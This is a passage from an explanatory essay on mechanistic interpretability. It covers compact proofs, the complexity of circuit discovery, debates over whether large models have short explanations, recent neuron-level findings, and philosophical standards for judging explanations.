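A similar disagreement arose over modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). Researchers had described two different mechanisms, nicknamed "clock" and "pizza", and had found both in the same network. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the apparently different solutions are all versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. If they are right, part of the disagreement was about the level of description,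 because two networks can share an algorithm and still differ at Marr's implementation level.

### Why small errors add up

The small part that a nearly correct explanation leaves out can ruin a proof. Suppose a calculation adds up 10,000 numbers, each too high or too low by 0.01. If the direction of each error is random, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically off by about 1, but if they all go in the same direction, the total is off by 100. A proof has to allow for an error of 100 unless it includes a reason why that can't happen.

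Gross and colleagues faced this trade-off with the attention scores, which come from multiplying four matrices together. The product has one dominant pattern and a small remainder. Multiplying everything out would show that the remainder is small, but it would require the operations that the shorter proof was meant to avoid. The shorter proof instead splits each matrix into a dominant pattern and a remainder, then calculates how much error the four remainders could cause together in the worst case.

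In Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides from a talk on the project, the remainder can shift the scores of two numbers relative to each other by at most about 1.8, but the matrix-by-matrix method can only guarantee that the shift is below about 97. With a limit that loose, the program can't rule out that the remainder overwhelms the preference for larger numbers, so the accuracy bound becomes useless. Cruder treatment of errors elsewhere in the network weakened the bound just as much. One kind of proof guaranteed, on average, right answers for only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

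If the errors had a pattern, a proof could use it to show that they cancel. Gross and colleagues call them "structureless", meaning that nobody has found such a pattern. They speculate that many networks have no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up, and that this may just be a fact about the particular weights.

Depth makes the problem worse, because each layer can magnify the errors from the one before. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the rule for a proof that goes through a network layer by layer:

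error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error

Here K is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. Suppose K is 2 for every layer and each layer adds a new error of 0.01. The bound on the total error is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two, and 0.07 after three. After ten layers it is about 10, and after thirty it is over 10 million. The actual errors may stay tiny, because they would grow this fast only if they lined up with the most sensitive direction of every layer. The bound would stay small if every layer shrank differences, but the proof has to use the network's actual K.

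### Attempts on larger networks

The networks that find the largest of four numbers have no MLP layers, which hold many of the parameters in a typical language model. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied such a layer in small transformers that do clock arithmetic. They found that its ReLU units in effect calculate an integral by adding up many small pieces. This let them bound the layer's error without checking every input, using a number of operations proportional to the layer's parameter count.

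All these proofs took a lot of human work because someone had to design a new one for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a general recipe that could avoid this work. A crosscoder is a second, simpler network that learns to describe the activations in many layers at once, using a single list of features. If any crosscoder could be turned into a proof, nobody would have to write a separate proof for each model.

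The main test used a crosscoder with 1,536 features on a model with about 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The recipe gives a useful bound for a single ordinary layer but not for the full model, partly because the crosscoder describes deeper layers less accurately. The first layer scored above 0.9 and the last scored 0.13, on a scale where 1 means that replacing a layer's activations with the crosscoder's version does no harm and 0 means that it is as bad as wiping them out. These are measured losses rather than worst cases, so better proof techniques alone wouldn't fix them.

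In the same experiments, the crosscoder described each neuron's input as a mixture of features, and the researchers shortened this description by keeping only the largest feature for each neuron and token. With an ordinary crosscoder, the short description preserved about 10% of the performance that the full one preserved. Training the crosscoder to concentrate on one feature at a time raised this to 63%. Pushing that training harder made the full description worse, and at one setting it lost half its score in the middle layer. Still, the rise from 10% to 63% suggests that some of the loss from shortening comes from a poor choice of features rather than from shortening itself.

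Another option is to change the network by fine-tuning it (training it further). The Topos Institute slides list this as a possible fix for compounding errors, along with random sampling and less strict forms of argument. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites a then-forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Mehta and colleagues on fine-tuning a network to match its interpretation. If training removes the unexplained noise, a proof doesn't have to account for it. But the explanation then describes the altered network, and anyone who wanted to understand the original would have to show that the two work in the same way.

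Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as a gold standard for judging explanations, but say nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, is more pessimistic. It argues in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal, and is trying to develop revisable estimates instead.

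### How hard is it to find a small circuit?

Someone has to find an explanation before anyone can turn it into a proof. People can find one by inspecting the weights of a model with 8,320 parameters, but a large model needs an automatic search. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how difficult such searches are for networks made of ordinary layers.

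A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network after every other unit is removed. The whole network meets this definition, so a search for a shorter explanation also has to limit the circuit's size, say to fifty units. Adolfi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a sufficient circuit exists within a given size limit is NP-complete, even for a single input. This means a computer can quickly check a proposed circuit, but no known method quickly finds one in every network. No such method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

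Testing every circuit would take too long. A network with only 100 units has about 10^30 possible circuits, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. Cleverer methods can skip most of the candidates in some networks, but not in all.

Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every input is even harder. Even checking a proposed circuit is difficult, because it may require searching a vast number of inputs for one where the circuit fails. Adolfi and colleagues showed that this version belongs to a class of problems that complexity theorists believe is harder than NP. They think the gap between the two versions helps explain "interpretability illusions", where a circuit matches the model on the researchers' test data but not on other inputs.

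Finding a circuit that is only close to the smallest is still hard. Adolfi and colleagues considered five standard kinds of approximation, including methods that may occasionally fail, and ruled all of them out for the main versions of the problem. The search remains hard even when the network is shallow. They found similar barriers for related tasks, such as finding a small set of units whose removal changes the output.

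A weaker goal, finding a "quasi-minimal" circuit, is easy to reach. Such a circuit is sufficient to reproduce the network's output and contains at least one unit known to be essential to it. To find one for a given input, researchers can delete units from the whole network one by one until the output changes, then put the last unit back. This takes at most one run per unit. The result may still contain many units that do nothing useful, and a different order of deletion may produce a different circuit.

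Automated circuit discovery, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, similarly removes components whose loss has little effect. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is good at finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why its results are often useful but vary so much, include unnecessary parts, and fail on new inputs. A researcher who uses such a method can reasonably say that certain units are enough for a given input and that a particular one is essential to the circuit, but showing that the circuit is the smallest possible would take a much harder search.

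For a single input, researchers can translate the search for a small circuit into a logic problem and give it to a SAT solver, a program that often handles NP-complete problems well. They can also easily find units that respond strongly to one set of examples and weakly to another, though the microprocessor study shows how misleading such units can be. More recent work, such as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), looks for automated ways to discover circuits with provable guarantees.

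The hardness results are about the worst case, and trained networks could be easier to search. For example, they might contain many interchangeable circuits, so a simple search would probably find a good one. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but think the experimental evidence so far is against it.

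## Do large models have short explanations at all?

No search can find a short explanation of a network that doesn't have one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability rests on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms a network learns when it generalises, meaning it does well on inputs that weren't in its training data. They call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

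### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

In the strong version of the conjecture, humans can understand everything that is important for the network's behaviour, and in the weak version they can understand most of it. Both versions cover only intelligences "within some explanatory complexity class", and Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave defining that class to future work. Until it is defined, it's hard to say exactly what would refute the conjecture.

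An explanation counts as understandable if people can grasp it given as much time as they need, along with good explanations, memory aids and other tools, so one that takes a year to learn would still count. The main threat to understanding is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which a network relies on but nobody can translate into terms a person could grasp. A merely unfamiliar concept isn't alien, because people can learn it.

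Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that they offer no arguments for the conjecture, but they give a reason to expect some structure in a network. The world has regularities, so the training data has them too, and a network generalises by learning them. Regularities also make short descriptions possible. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions over time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use an analogy from the physicist David Deutsch that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so perhaps some minds can understand any other mind of the same class.

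This doesn't show that the explanation is short enough for people to understand. A network with 14 gigabytes of parameters that learned from 14 terabytes of text is a thousand times smaller than its data, so it must have found a lot of structure. But 14 gigabytes is still as much data as seven million pages of text. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use the example of a zip file to point out that compression doesn't guarantee understanding.

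Some knowledge has no shorter form than a full list. No rule leads from "Australia" to "Canberra", so a model that knows 200 capitals has to store about 200 pairs, and a complete explanation has to list them. "The model looks up the capital" is shorter, but it leaves out what the model will answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks memorise some answers and sometimes use "bags of faulty heuristics", which may not make interesting explanations.

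Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider even the weak version essential to the field. If most of a model's important concepts were alien, researchers could measure every activation perfectly and still have no human concepts to translate them into. A convincing disproof should make researchers reconsider what they work on. This seems a little too strong, since someone who only wants to detect deception needs to understand the concepts involved in deception, not most of the model. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also care about what people can learn from machines. If the conjecture is true, people can learn whatever machines learn, including new science, but if it's false, they may end up living in a world built on knowledge that no human understands.

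### The case against

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reject what the principle requires, though they don't discuss it by name. They say it is only an assumption that a model reasons by processes a human could grasp.

They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If that were possible, the model could probably have been far smaller. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

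An explanation of a large model could be enormous in total but short for any one part, like a long proof divided into lemmas. Biologists understand cells this way. Their knowledge of the cell fills shelves, but they can look up one process at a time. So even if no single paragraph could explain everything a model does, optimists about explaining large models could still be right.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare AI models to other complex systems, pointing out that meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. But the weather is an odd example, because meteorologists do have short explanations for it, in terms of fronts, pressure and so on. Hendrycks and Hiscott would agree, since they recommend representation engineering, which works from the top down with patterns of activity across many neurons. Ayonrinde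 and Jaburi, on the other side, concede that it may be difficult or impossible to turn low-level explanations into higher-level ones. So a good part of this dispute is about which level to look for explanations at.

The parking example is more worrying for the optimists. Drivers often can't say why they chose one space over the next, because many small influences affected the decision. If a model's decisions are like that, describing them at a higher level won't give a shorter explanation unless the small influences happen to fall into groups.

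The hardest objection to answer is that much of a model's complexity may be there to handle unusual cases that no simple rule gets right. A shortened explanation leaves those cases out first. An explanation that is right about 99.9% of a billion requests is wrong about a million of them, and the dangerous cases are often rare ones. Researchers could attach a list of exceptions, but they would have to find them all, and the explanation would no longer be short.

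Finally, Hendrycks and Hiscott point to the field's record. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the neurons behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the neurons did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. DeepMind later gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Sparse autoencoders are second networks that rewrite a model's activations as a mixture of a few features from a long list. Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to decompose whole models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) attributes this change partly to the need for safety work on current models.

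Sparse autoencoders may have given disappointing results because models have no readable features, or because a second network is a poor way to look for them. Several results from 2026 favour the latter explanation.

### What single neurons do

An explanation of a model has to refer to its parts, and the obvious candidates are neurons, the hidden units in its MLP layers. Many researchers had given up on neurons because so many looked polysemantic. The leading theory for this was superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons represents unrelated features with the same neurons. If it was right, researchers would have to separate the features, for example with a sparse autoencoder, and study that approximation of the network instead.

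Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, revisits InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer contained almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions were interpretable too, but their concepts were coarser, with one neuron for cars in general instead of several for different kinds.

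For language models, he reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He split each neuron into two halves, its positive and negative activations, and counted them separately. Roughly 90% of the halves had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model as interpretable.

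The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata admits. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who watched the neuron develop can see the connection, but someone who saw only the finished neuron could reasonably count two jobs. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch.

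Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer tests. AI agents described neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but this task was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair. They still found some neurons that were genuinely polysemantic.

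In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron contributes as well as what makes it fire. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. By moving neurons' outputs to other layers, they also found that a neuron's contribution means roughly the same thing in most layers.

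One of their examples comes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. A single neuron adds the name "John" both when the prompt is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is hard to interpret from its inputs but easy to interpret from its output. Because it adds "John" in both cases, its output explains little about why the model wrote the name in response to a particular prompt, which also depends on what activated the neuron.

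Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. Neurons beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's complaint about simple baselines still partly holds.

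Even if individual neurons are readable, superposition could remain elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. Information passes between neurons through that stream, so it could still be hard to interpret there. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that it is also unclear how far the findings apply to companies' private models.

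### Readable parts and the connections between them

If every neuron had an accurate label, a line of the trace such as 0.0173 × −1.42 = −0.0246 might become "the neuron for French cities slightly lowers the score of 'Rome'". The reader would know what each line was about, and a short phrase would replace a long description of when each neuron fires. But the explanation would still contain just as many statements about how neurons affect one another.

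For a narrow task, the number of neurons needed for an explanation can be manageable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, so that "The parents" leads to "are" and "The parent" to "is". They estimated how much each neuron contributes to the choice of verb, kept the neurons with the highest scores, and fixed all the others at their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly.

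Two hundred neurons is very few for a model with 8 billion parameters, but the test was narrow. It fixed the other neurons at their average values and left the rest of the model, including attention, running as usual. The 200 neurons therefore account for the choice between "is" and "are", but not for why the model was about to write a verb. The test sentences also followed four simple templates.

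Predicting ordinary text takes many more neurons. A group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models. For each token, they kept only the strongest neurons and zeroed the rest, then measured how many they had to keep for the loss (how far off the model's predictions are) to rise by no more than 2.9%. They took that limit from Tigges and colleagues, who had removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in their model's selected experts at that cost. In these four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

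| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

This is a first post by a little-known group, and the comparison is slightly unfair to large models. Their loss is lower, so 2.9% of it is a smaller allowance in absolute terms. The group also found that the 92.2% figure overstates how many active neurons the rule used by Tigges and colleagues removes from Goodfire's model. One expert in that model is always on, and they didn't apply the rule to it. If that expert is counted, the rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

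The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of neurons. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n neurons, so 200 neurons make 19,900 pairs and 286,000 neurons make about 41 billion. A neuron could affect any neuron in a later layer through the residual stream, so only pairs in the same layer can be ruled out. At two operations per parameter, the full trace for one token in a model with 27 billion parameters has about 54 billion operations. An explanation that listed all 41 billion pairs would be about three-quarters as long as the trace it was meant to replace.

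Most of those connections are probably very weak, and researchers can leave out the weak ones if they show that their combined effect doesn't matter. This was difficult to show in the compact proofs. The need to account for combined effects also helps explain why Cammarata's 90% is so far from the figure given by Jacob Hilton of ARC, who wrote, according to *Media Monitor*, that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata is counting neurons with a clear function, and a person can know the function of nearly every neuron without knowing how they produce an answer together.

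The best hope for a short explanation is that neurons work in groups. Arora and colleagues studied questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that small sets of neurons handled separate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and that changing these neurons' activations changed the model's answer. The explanation "Dallas, so Texas, so Austin" has only two connections, however many neurons are involved in each. But they took this task from an earlier study that had already found such steps in another model. Knowing which groups to look for is much harder when a model is writing a legal brief.

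### Training a network to have fewer connections

If connections are the problem, one option is to train a network with few of them. A team at OpenAI led by Leo Gao did this in November 2025 with weight-sparse transformers, in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training update, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. They started with most weights in use and gradually reduced the number they kept, which allowed time for training to find a solution that works with few connections.

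A zero weight is a missing connection, and removing connections reduces the number of paths through a network more with each step. If each unit gets input from 1,000 others, a million two-step paths lead into it, compared with 100 if each unit has only ten inputs.

To find a circuit, the researchers choose a simple task, such as closing quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They then search for the smallest set of units that can do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activation. In the quotation-mark circuit, one unit detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention step copies that information to the end of the text. They found that circuits in sparse models were smaller than circuits for the same tasks in dense models with equal loss.

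At a fixed size, removing weights makes a network's predictions worse, and making the network larger to compensate takes a lot of computing power, because ordinary AI chips multiply by zero as slowly as by any other number. If only 1% of a network's weights are nonzero, it needs 100 billion weights in total to have a billion nonzero ones, and it takes about as much arithmetic as a dense network with 100 billion. The OpenAI models were therefore small and far less capable than the leading models of the time.

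Researchers are still looking for ways to make networks readable from the start. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists weight-sparse training alongside methods that make a model's features or attention sparse. Like fine-tuning a network to match its explanation, these methods all produce a different network, though its circuits may suggest what to look for in an ordinary one.

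## What standards can replace exactness, and where are they subjective?

Nobody yet knows how much of a large model has a short explanation, but researchers keep proposing explanations and need a way to decide which are better. They can't require exact agreement with the network, because for a large model only a full step-by-step trace would meet that standard. They can instead ask whether an explanation is simple, covers many cases, holds up on new ones and is useful to someone. People often complain that these standards are subjective, which can mean at least three things.

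### Three meanings of "subjective"

A standard can depend on what the reader knows. "It computes exclusive-or" is a good description of a small network for a programmer but useless to someone who doesn't know the term. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanations "theory-laden" because the best one depends on the concepts and expectations the reader starts with.

A standard can also depend on what the reader wants to do with an explanation. An engineer who wants to make a chatbot slightly more polite can use a rough account, but a regulator who wants a guarantee about an aircraft controller needs a more precise one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this dependence "value-laden" and quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They add that someone also has to choose how to measure precision.

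Finally, a standard can be a matter of taste. Two readers with the same knowledge and purpose may still prefer different explanations, and no further fact would show that either is wrong.

A standard for explanations can depend on the reader without being arbitrary, because only taste makes a standard arbitrary. Whether a shoe fits depends on the foot, but a shop assistant can measure the foot, and two assistants will usually agree. Similarly, once we know who the reader is and what they need, it can be a fact that one explanation serves them better than another.

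Judging an explanation also unavoidably depends on the reader's knowledge and purposes. Sparse autoencoders find features without being told what to look for, but researchers who use them have already assumed that only a few features are active at once and that features combine by addition. The results therefore don't describe a model purely in its own terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They think interpretability is closer to climate science or public health than to theoretical physics, because what people plan to do with the results affects how much evidence they demand.

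### The tower and the shadow

In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen presents the best-known theory that makes explanation depend on the person asking. He introduces it with a story in which a guest at a French country house complains that a tower's shadow spoils the terrace at teatime. The owner replies that he built the tower 175 feet high, one foot for each year since Marie Antoinette's birth, and that the tower's height and the sun's position determine the shadow's length.

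That night a maid gives the guest a different explanation. The owner had killed a woman he loved and vowed that the tower's shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high. The maid explains the height by the shadow, which reverses the owner's explanation, even though the geometry is the same in both.

Van Fraassen concludes that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that a why-question has three parts:

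- the topic, which is the fact to be explained
- the contrast class, which is the set of alternatives that the questioner has in mind
- the relevance relation, which fixes what sort of reason the questioner wants

The same why-question can need different answers depending on its contrast class, the alternatives being considered. If "Why did Adam eat the apple?" means why he ate it rather than a pear, the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. If it means why he ate it rather than refusing, the answer has to give his motive. The answer also depends on the relevance relation, the kind of explanation wanted. "Because the heart pumps it" and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" both explain why blood circulates, but the first gives a cause and the second a function.

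Research on neural networks also has contrast classes, though people don't always state them. For example, the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found explain why Llama wrote "are" rather than "is". But someone who asks only "why did it write 'are'?" may want to know why it wrote a verb at all.

Van Fraassen judges an answer by whether it is likely to be true, whether it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether other answers do better. An answer can favour the topic without making it more probable. To adapt his example, suppose there are 1,000 possible outcomes. Ten have a probability of 9.9% each, and the rest share the remaining 1%. New information lowers one of the ten to 9% and spreads the other 91% evenly over the rest, about 0.09% each. That outcome is now slightly less likely, but it used to be tied with nine others and is now about a hundred times as likely as any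 other.

An explanation can also lose its value when we find a better one. One university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, so being a woman seemed to help explain why an applicant named Janet was rejected. But each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, and women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Once we know which department Janet applied to, her sex adds nothing to the explanation.

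### Can anything explain anything?

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that this theory puts no limit on what can count as relevant. They gave the example of asking why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year. If the questioner's relevance relation is "astral influence", a true description of where the planets were that day is a relevant answer, and an astrologer could derive the date from it.

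The problem arises for any two true statements. For example, we can define a relation that holds only between "the Eiffel Tower is made of iron" and "the model wrote 'Paris'". If the questioner uses this as the relevance relation, the fact that the tower is made of iron is the only possible explanation of the output.

Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that Kitcher and Salmon misread the theory. Van Fraassen wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", so accepted science determines which factors are relevant, and the questioner's interests only select among them. Astrology isn't one of those factors, so on this reading van Fraassen would reject the question about Kennedy's stars before anyone tried to answer it. Lloyd and Anderson add that his critics have no other way to rule out astrology, because they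 also rely on current science to decide what is relevant.

Requiring explanations to use only relations that current science approves keeps the theory of explanation from accepting astrology, but makes it less informative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that scientists sometimes agree that a theory is true but disagree about whether it explains something. The requirement doesn't help them resolve that disagreement.

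Interpretability researchers are often in this position. The teams that disagreed about whether cosets explain a network could all see the same weights and outputs, but they had no accepted theory of neural networks for deciding which properties were relevant. Unlike astrologers, who can't move planets to test their claims, researchers can change an activation and run the network again. This rules out many bad explanations, although it wasn't enough to settle the argument about cosets.

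The story of the tower is also less convincing than it looks. Critics say the owner's *desire* for a long shadow explains the height, and the shadow itself doesn't. So the maid is answering a question about the owner's intentions, and the owner is answering a different question, about light.

For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways explanation might depend on people's interests. The dependence is harmless if interests only decide what we want explained. One person may ask why a rod is bent now when it was straight yesterday, and another why it is bent when the rod next to it is straight, and each question can have an objective answer. The more radical claim is that even when the question is fully specified, whether an answer explains the fact still depends on who is asking, and the tower example doesn't establish this.

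### The explanatory virtues

If exactness isn't available and "whatever the reader wants" is too loose, we can judge explanations by a list of qualities that good ones share. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw such a list from the philosophy of science and give each quality a formula, so that different researchers can calculate the same thing. They call these qualities virtues because they believe explanations with more of them are more likely to be true. In the table, E is the explanation, x is the data it was fitted to, and P(x given E) is the probability of that data if the explanation is right.

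| Virtue | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | P(x given E) | It fits the known data |
| Precision | Average of log P(x given E) over the data to expect if E is true | It makes narrow, risky predictions |
| Co-explanation | log P(x given E) − sum of log P(each observation given E) | It predicts the observations better together than separately |
| Unification | Average of the co-explanation formula over possible data | It ties different cases together in general |
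| Parsimony | Number of entities in E | It refers to few things |
| Conciseness | Length of E in bits, given background knowledge | It is short to write down |
| Complexity, k(E) | Length of the shortest program that produces E | It has a short recipe |
| Fruitfulness | P(new data given E) | It fits data that nobody had seen |
| Hard to vary | log P(x given E) − k(E) is at a local maximum | Small changes make it worse |

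Parsimony, conciseness and complexity are three ways to measure simplicity, and lower numbers are better for each. The list also includes an appeal to general laws and consistency, meaning freedom from contradictions.

An explanation's precision doesn't depend on whether it is right. Suppose one explanation gives "Paris" a 99% chance of being the next word and "Rome" 1%, and another gives them 50% each. The first is more precise, at about −0.08 bits compared with −1 bit for the second. But if the model then writes "Rome", the first has a loss of about 6.6 bits, compared with only 1 bit for the second.

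A model that correctly answers ten questions about capital cities can illustrate co-explanation. One explanation is that each answer is a separate coin flip, which gives ten right answers a probability of 1 in 1,024. Another is that a single mechanism handles all ten questions and has a 50% chance of working, which gives ten right answers a probability of 1 in 2. Both explanations give any one answer a 50% chance of being right, but the single mechanism makes ten right answers 512 times as likely, so its co-explanation score is 9 bits, while the coin-flip explanation scores 0.

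An explanation can score high on co-explanation and still be bad. Conspiracy theories tie together many unrelated facts and can explain oddities that the official story leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* cites work by Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo on this, and says that such theories usually fail on simplicity because they need so many extra assumptions to explain why nobody has found the plot.

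The physicist David Deutsch proposed judging explanations by how hard they are to vary. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the sadness of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter spends part of each year in the underworld. One could replace Demeter with any other unhappy god and predict the same winters. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, doesn't allow this kind of substitution. It also correctly implies that the southern hemisphere has summer when the northern one has winter, which the story of Demeter gets wrong.

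Several of the formulas require judgment, even though they look objective. Conciseness depends on what the reader already knows, fruitfulness on which data counts as new, and parsimony on what counts as one entity. For example, an attention step could count as one entity or as thousands of weights.

The choice between measures of simplicity also matters in practice. Suppose a sparse autoencoder with 1,000 features needs ten of them to describe some activations, and one with a million features needs only six. The larger autoencoder's description is more parsimonious because it uses fewer features. But picking one feature from 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and picking one from a million takes about 20, so the descriptions need roughly 100 and 120 bits (ignoring how strongly each feature is active). The smaller autoencoder's description is therefore more concise. According to *Evaluating Explanations*,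 switching from parsimony to conciseness gave researchers a principled way to choose an autoencoder's size and stopped it from splitting features needlessly.

### Scoring the full trace

*Evaluating Explanations* also grades the trace against the list. The trace counts as a valid explanation because it meets Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions. It does as well as possible on accuracy and precision because it is a complete record of what happened.

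It does badly on nearly everything else. It has no co-explanation or unification, because it treats every input separately, and it appeals to no general laws. It is also not simple, fruitful or hard to vary, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations.

The grade for simplicity is beyond dispute, but the other two are more open to question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the trace isn't fruitful because it makes no new predictions, which is true if the trace is only a list of results for one input. But if the explanation also includes the weights and an instruction to do the same for any other input, it predicts every future output perfectly, so by the formula it is as fruitful as an explanation can be.

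They say that the trace is easy to vary because slightly changing one weight usually makes no difference to how well the model performs. But if accuracy means matching every intermediate value, changing a single digit reduces the trace's accuracy to zero. The trace is easy to vary only for a judge who tolerates small errors. A judge could therefore reverse both grades without misapplying a formula, by deciding differently what the explanation includes and how closely it must match.

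### Adding up the cost in bits

A long list of virtues leaves the problem of how to combine them. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, reduce the list to one quantity, the description length. They imagine someone who has to tell another person what a network does in as few bits as possible. That person can send an explanation and then a list of corrections for whatever the explanation gets wrong:

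total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections

A vague explanation is short but needs many corrections, while a trace needs none but is enormous. The best explanation lies between them, where another bit of detail would save less than a bit of corrections. This standard is closely related to being hard to vary. The number of bits needed to correct an explanation is the negative logarithm of its accuracy, so an explanation is hard to vary if any small change to it increases its total length, including corrections.

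Statisticians normally minimise the sum of an explanation's length and its error, because their data is noisy and they can't tell which errors matter. A neural network has no such noise, since anyone with the weights knows exactly what it computes. Gauderis and colleagues therefore treat length and error separately. The user sets a tolerance for error, then looks for the shortest explanation that stays within it. The tolerance applies to every component the explanation describes as well as to the final output, so an explanation that gets the right answers by the wrong method fails.

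The length of the explanation is where the reader comes in, and here they make another split:

length of the explanation ≤ structural cost + cost of interpretation

The structural cost is the number of bits needed to write down the network's parts and how they connect. Gauderis and colleagues call it objective because it depends only on the model. The cost of interpretation is what it takes to match those parts to concepts the reader has, and they accept that this is subjective. The sum of the two costs is an upper limit on the length of the shortest description, because a reader might find a shorter one that doesn't use the parts.

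They illustrate the structural cost with a small classifier that takes 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colours. They charge 8 bits for each parameter and 16 bits for each part or connection in the diagram:

| Way of dividing up the network | Parameters | Parts and connections | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour sections that share a hidden layer | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
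| Colour section cut off from the hidden layer | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |

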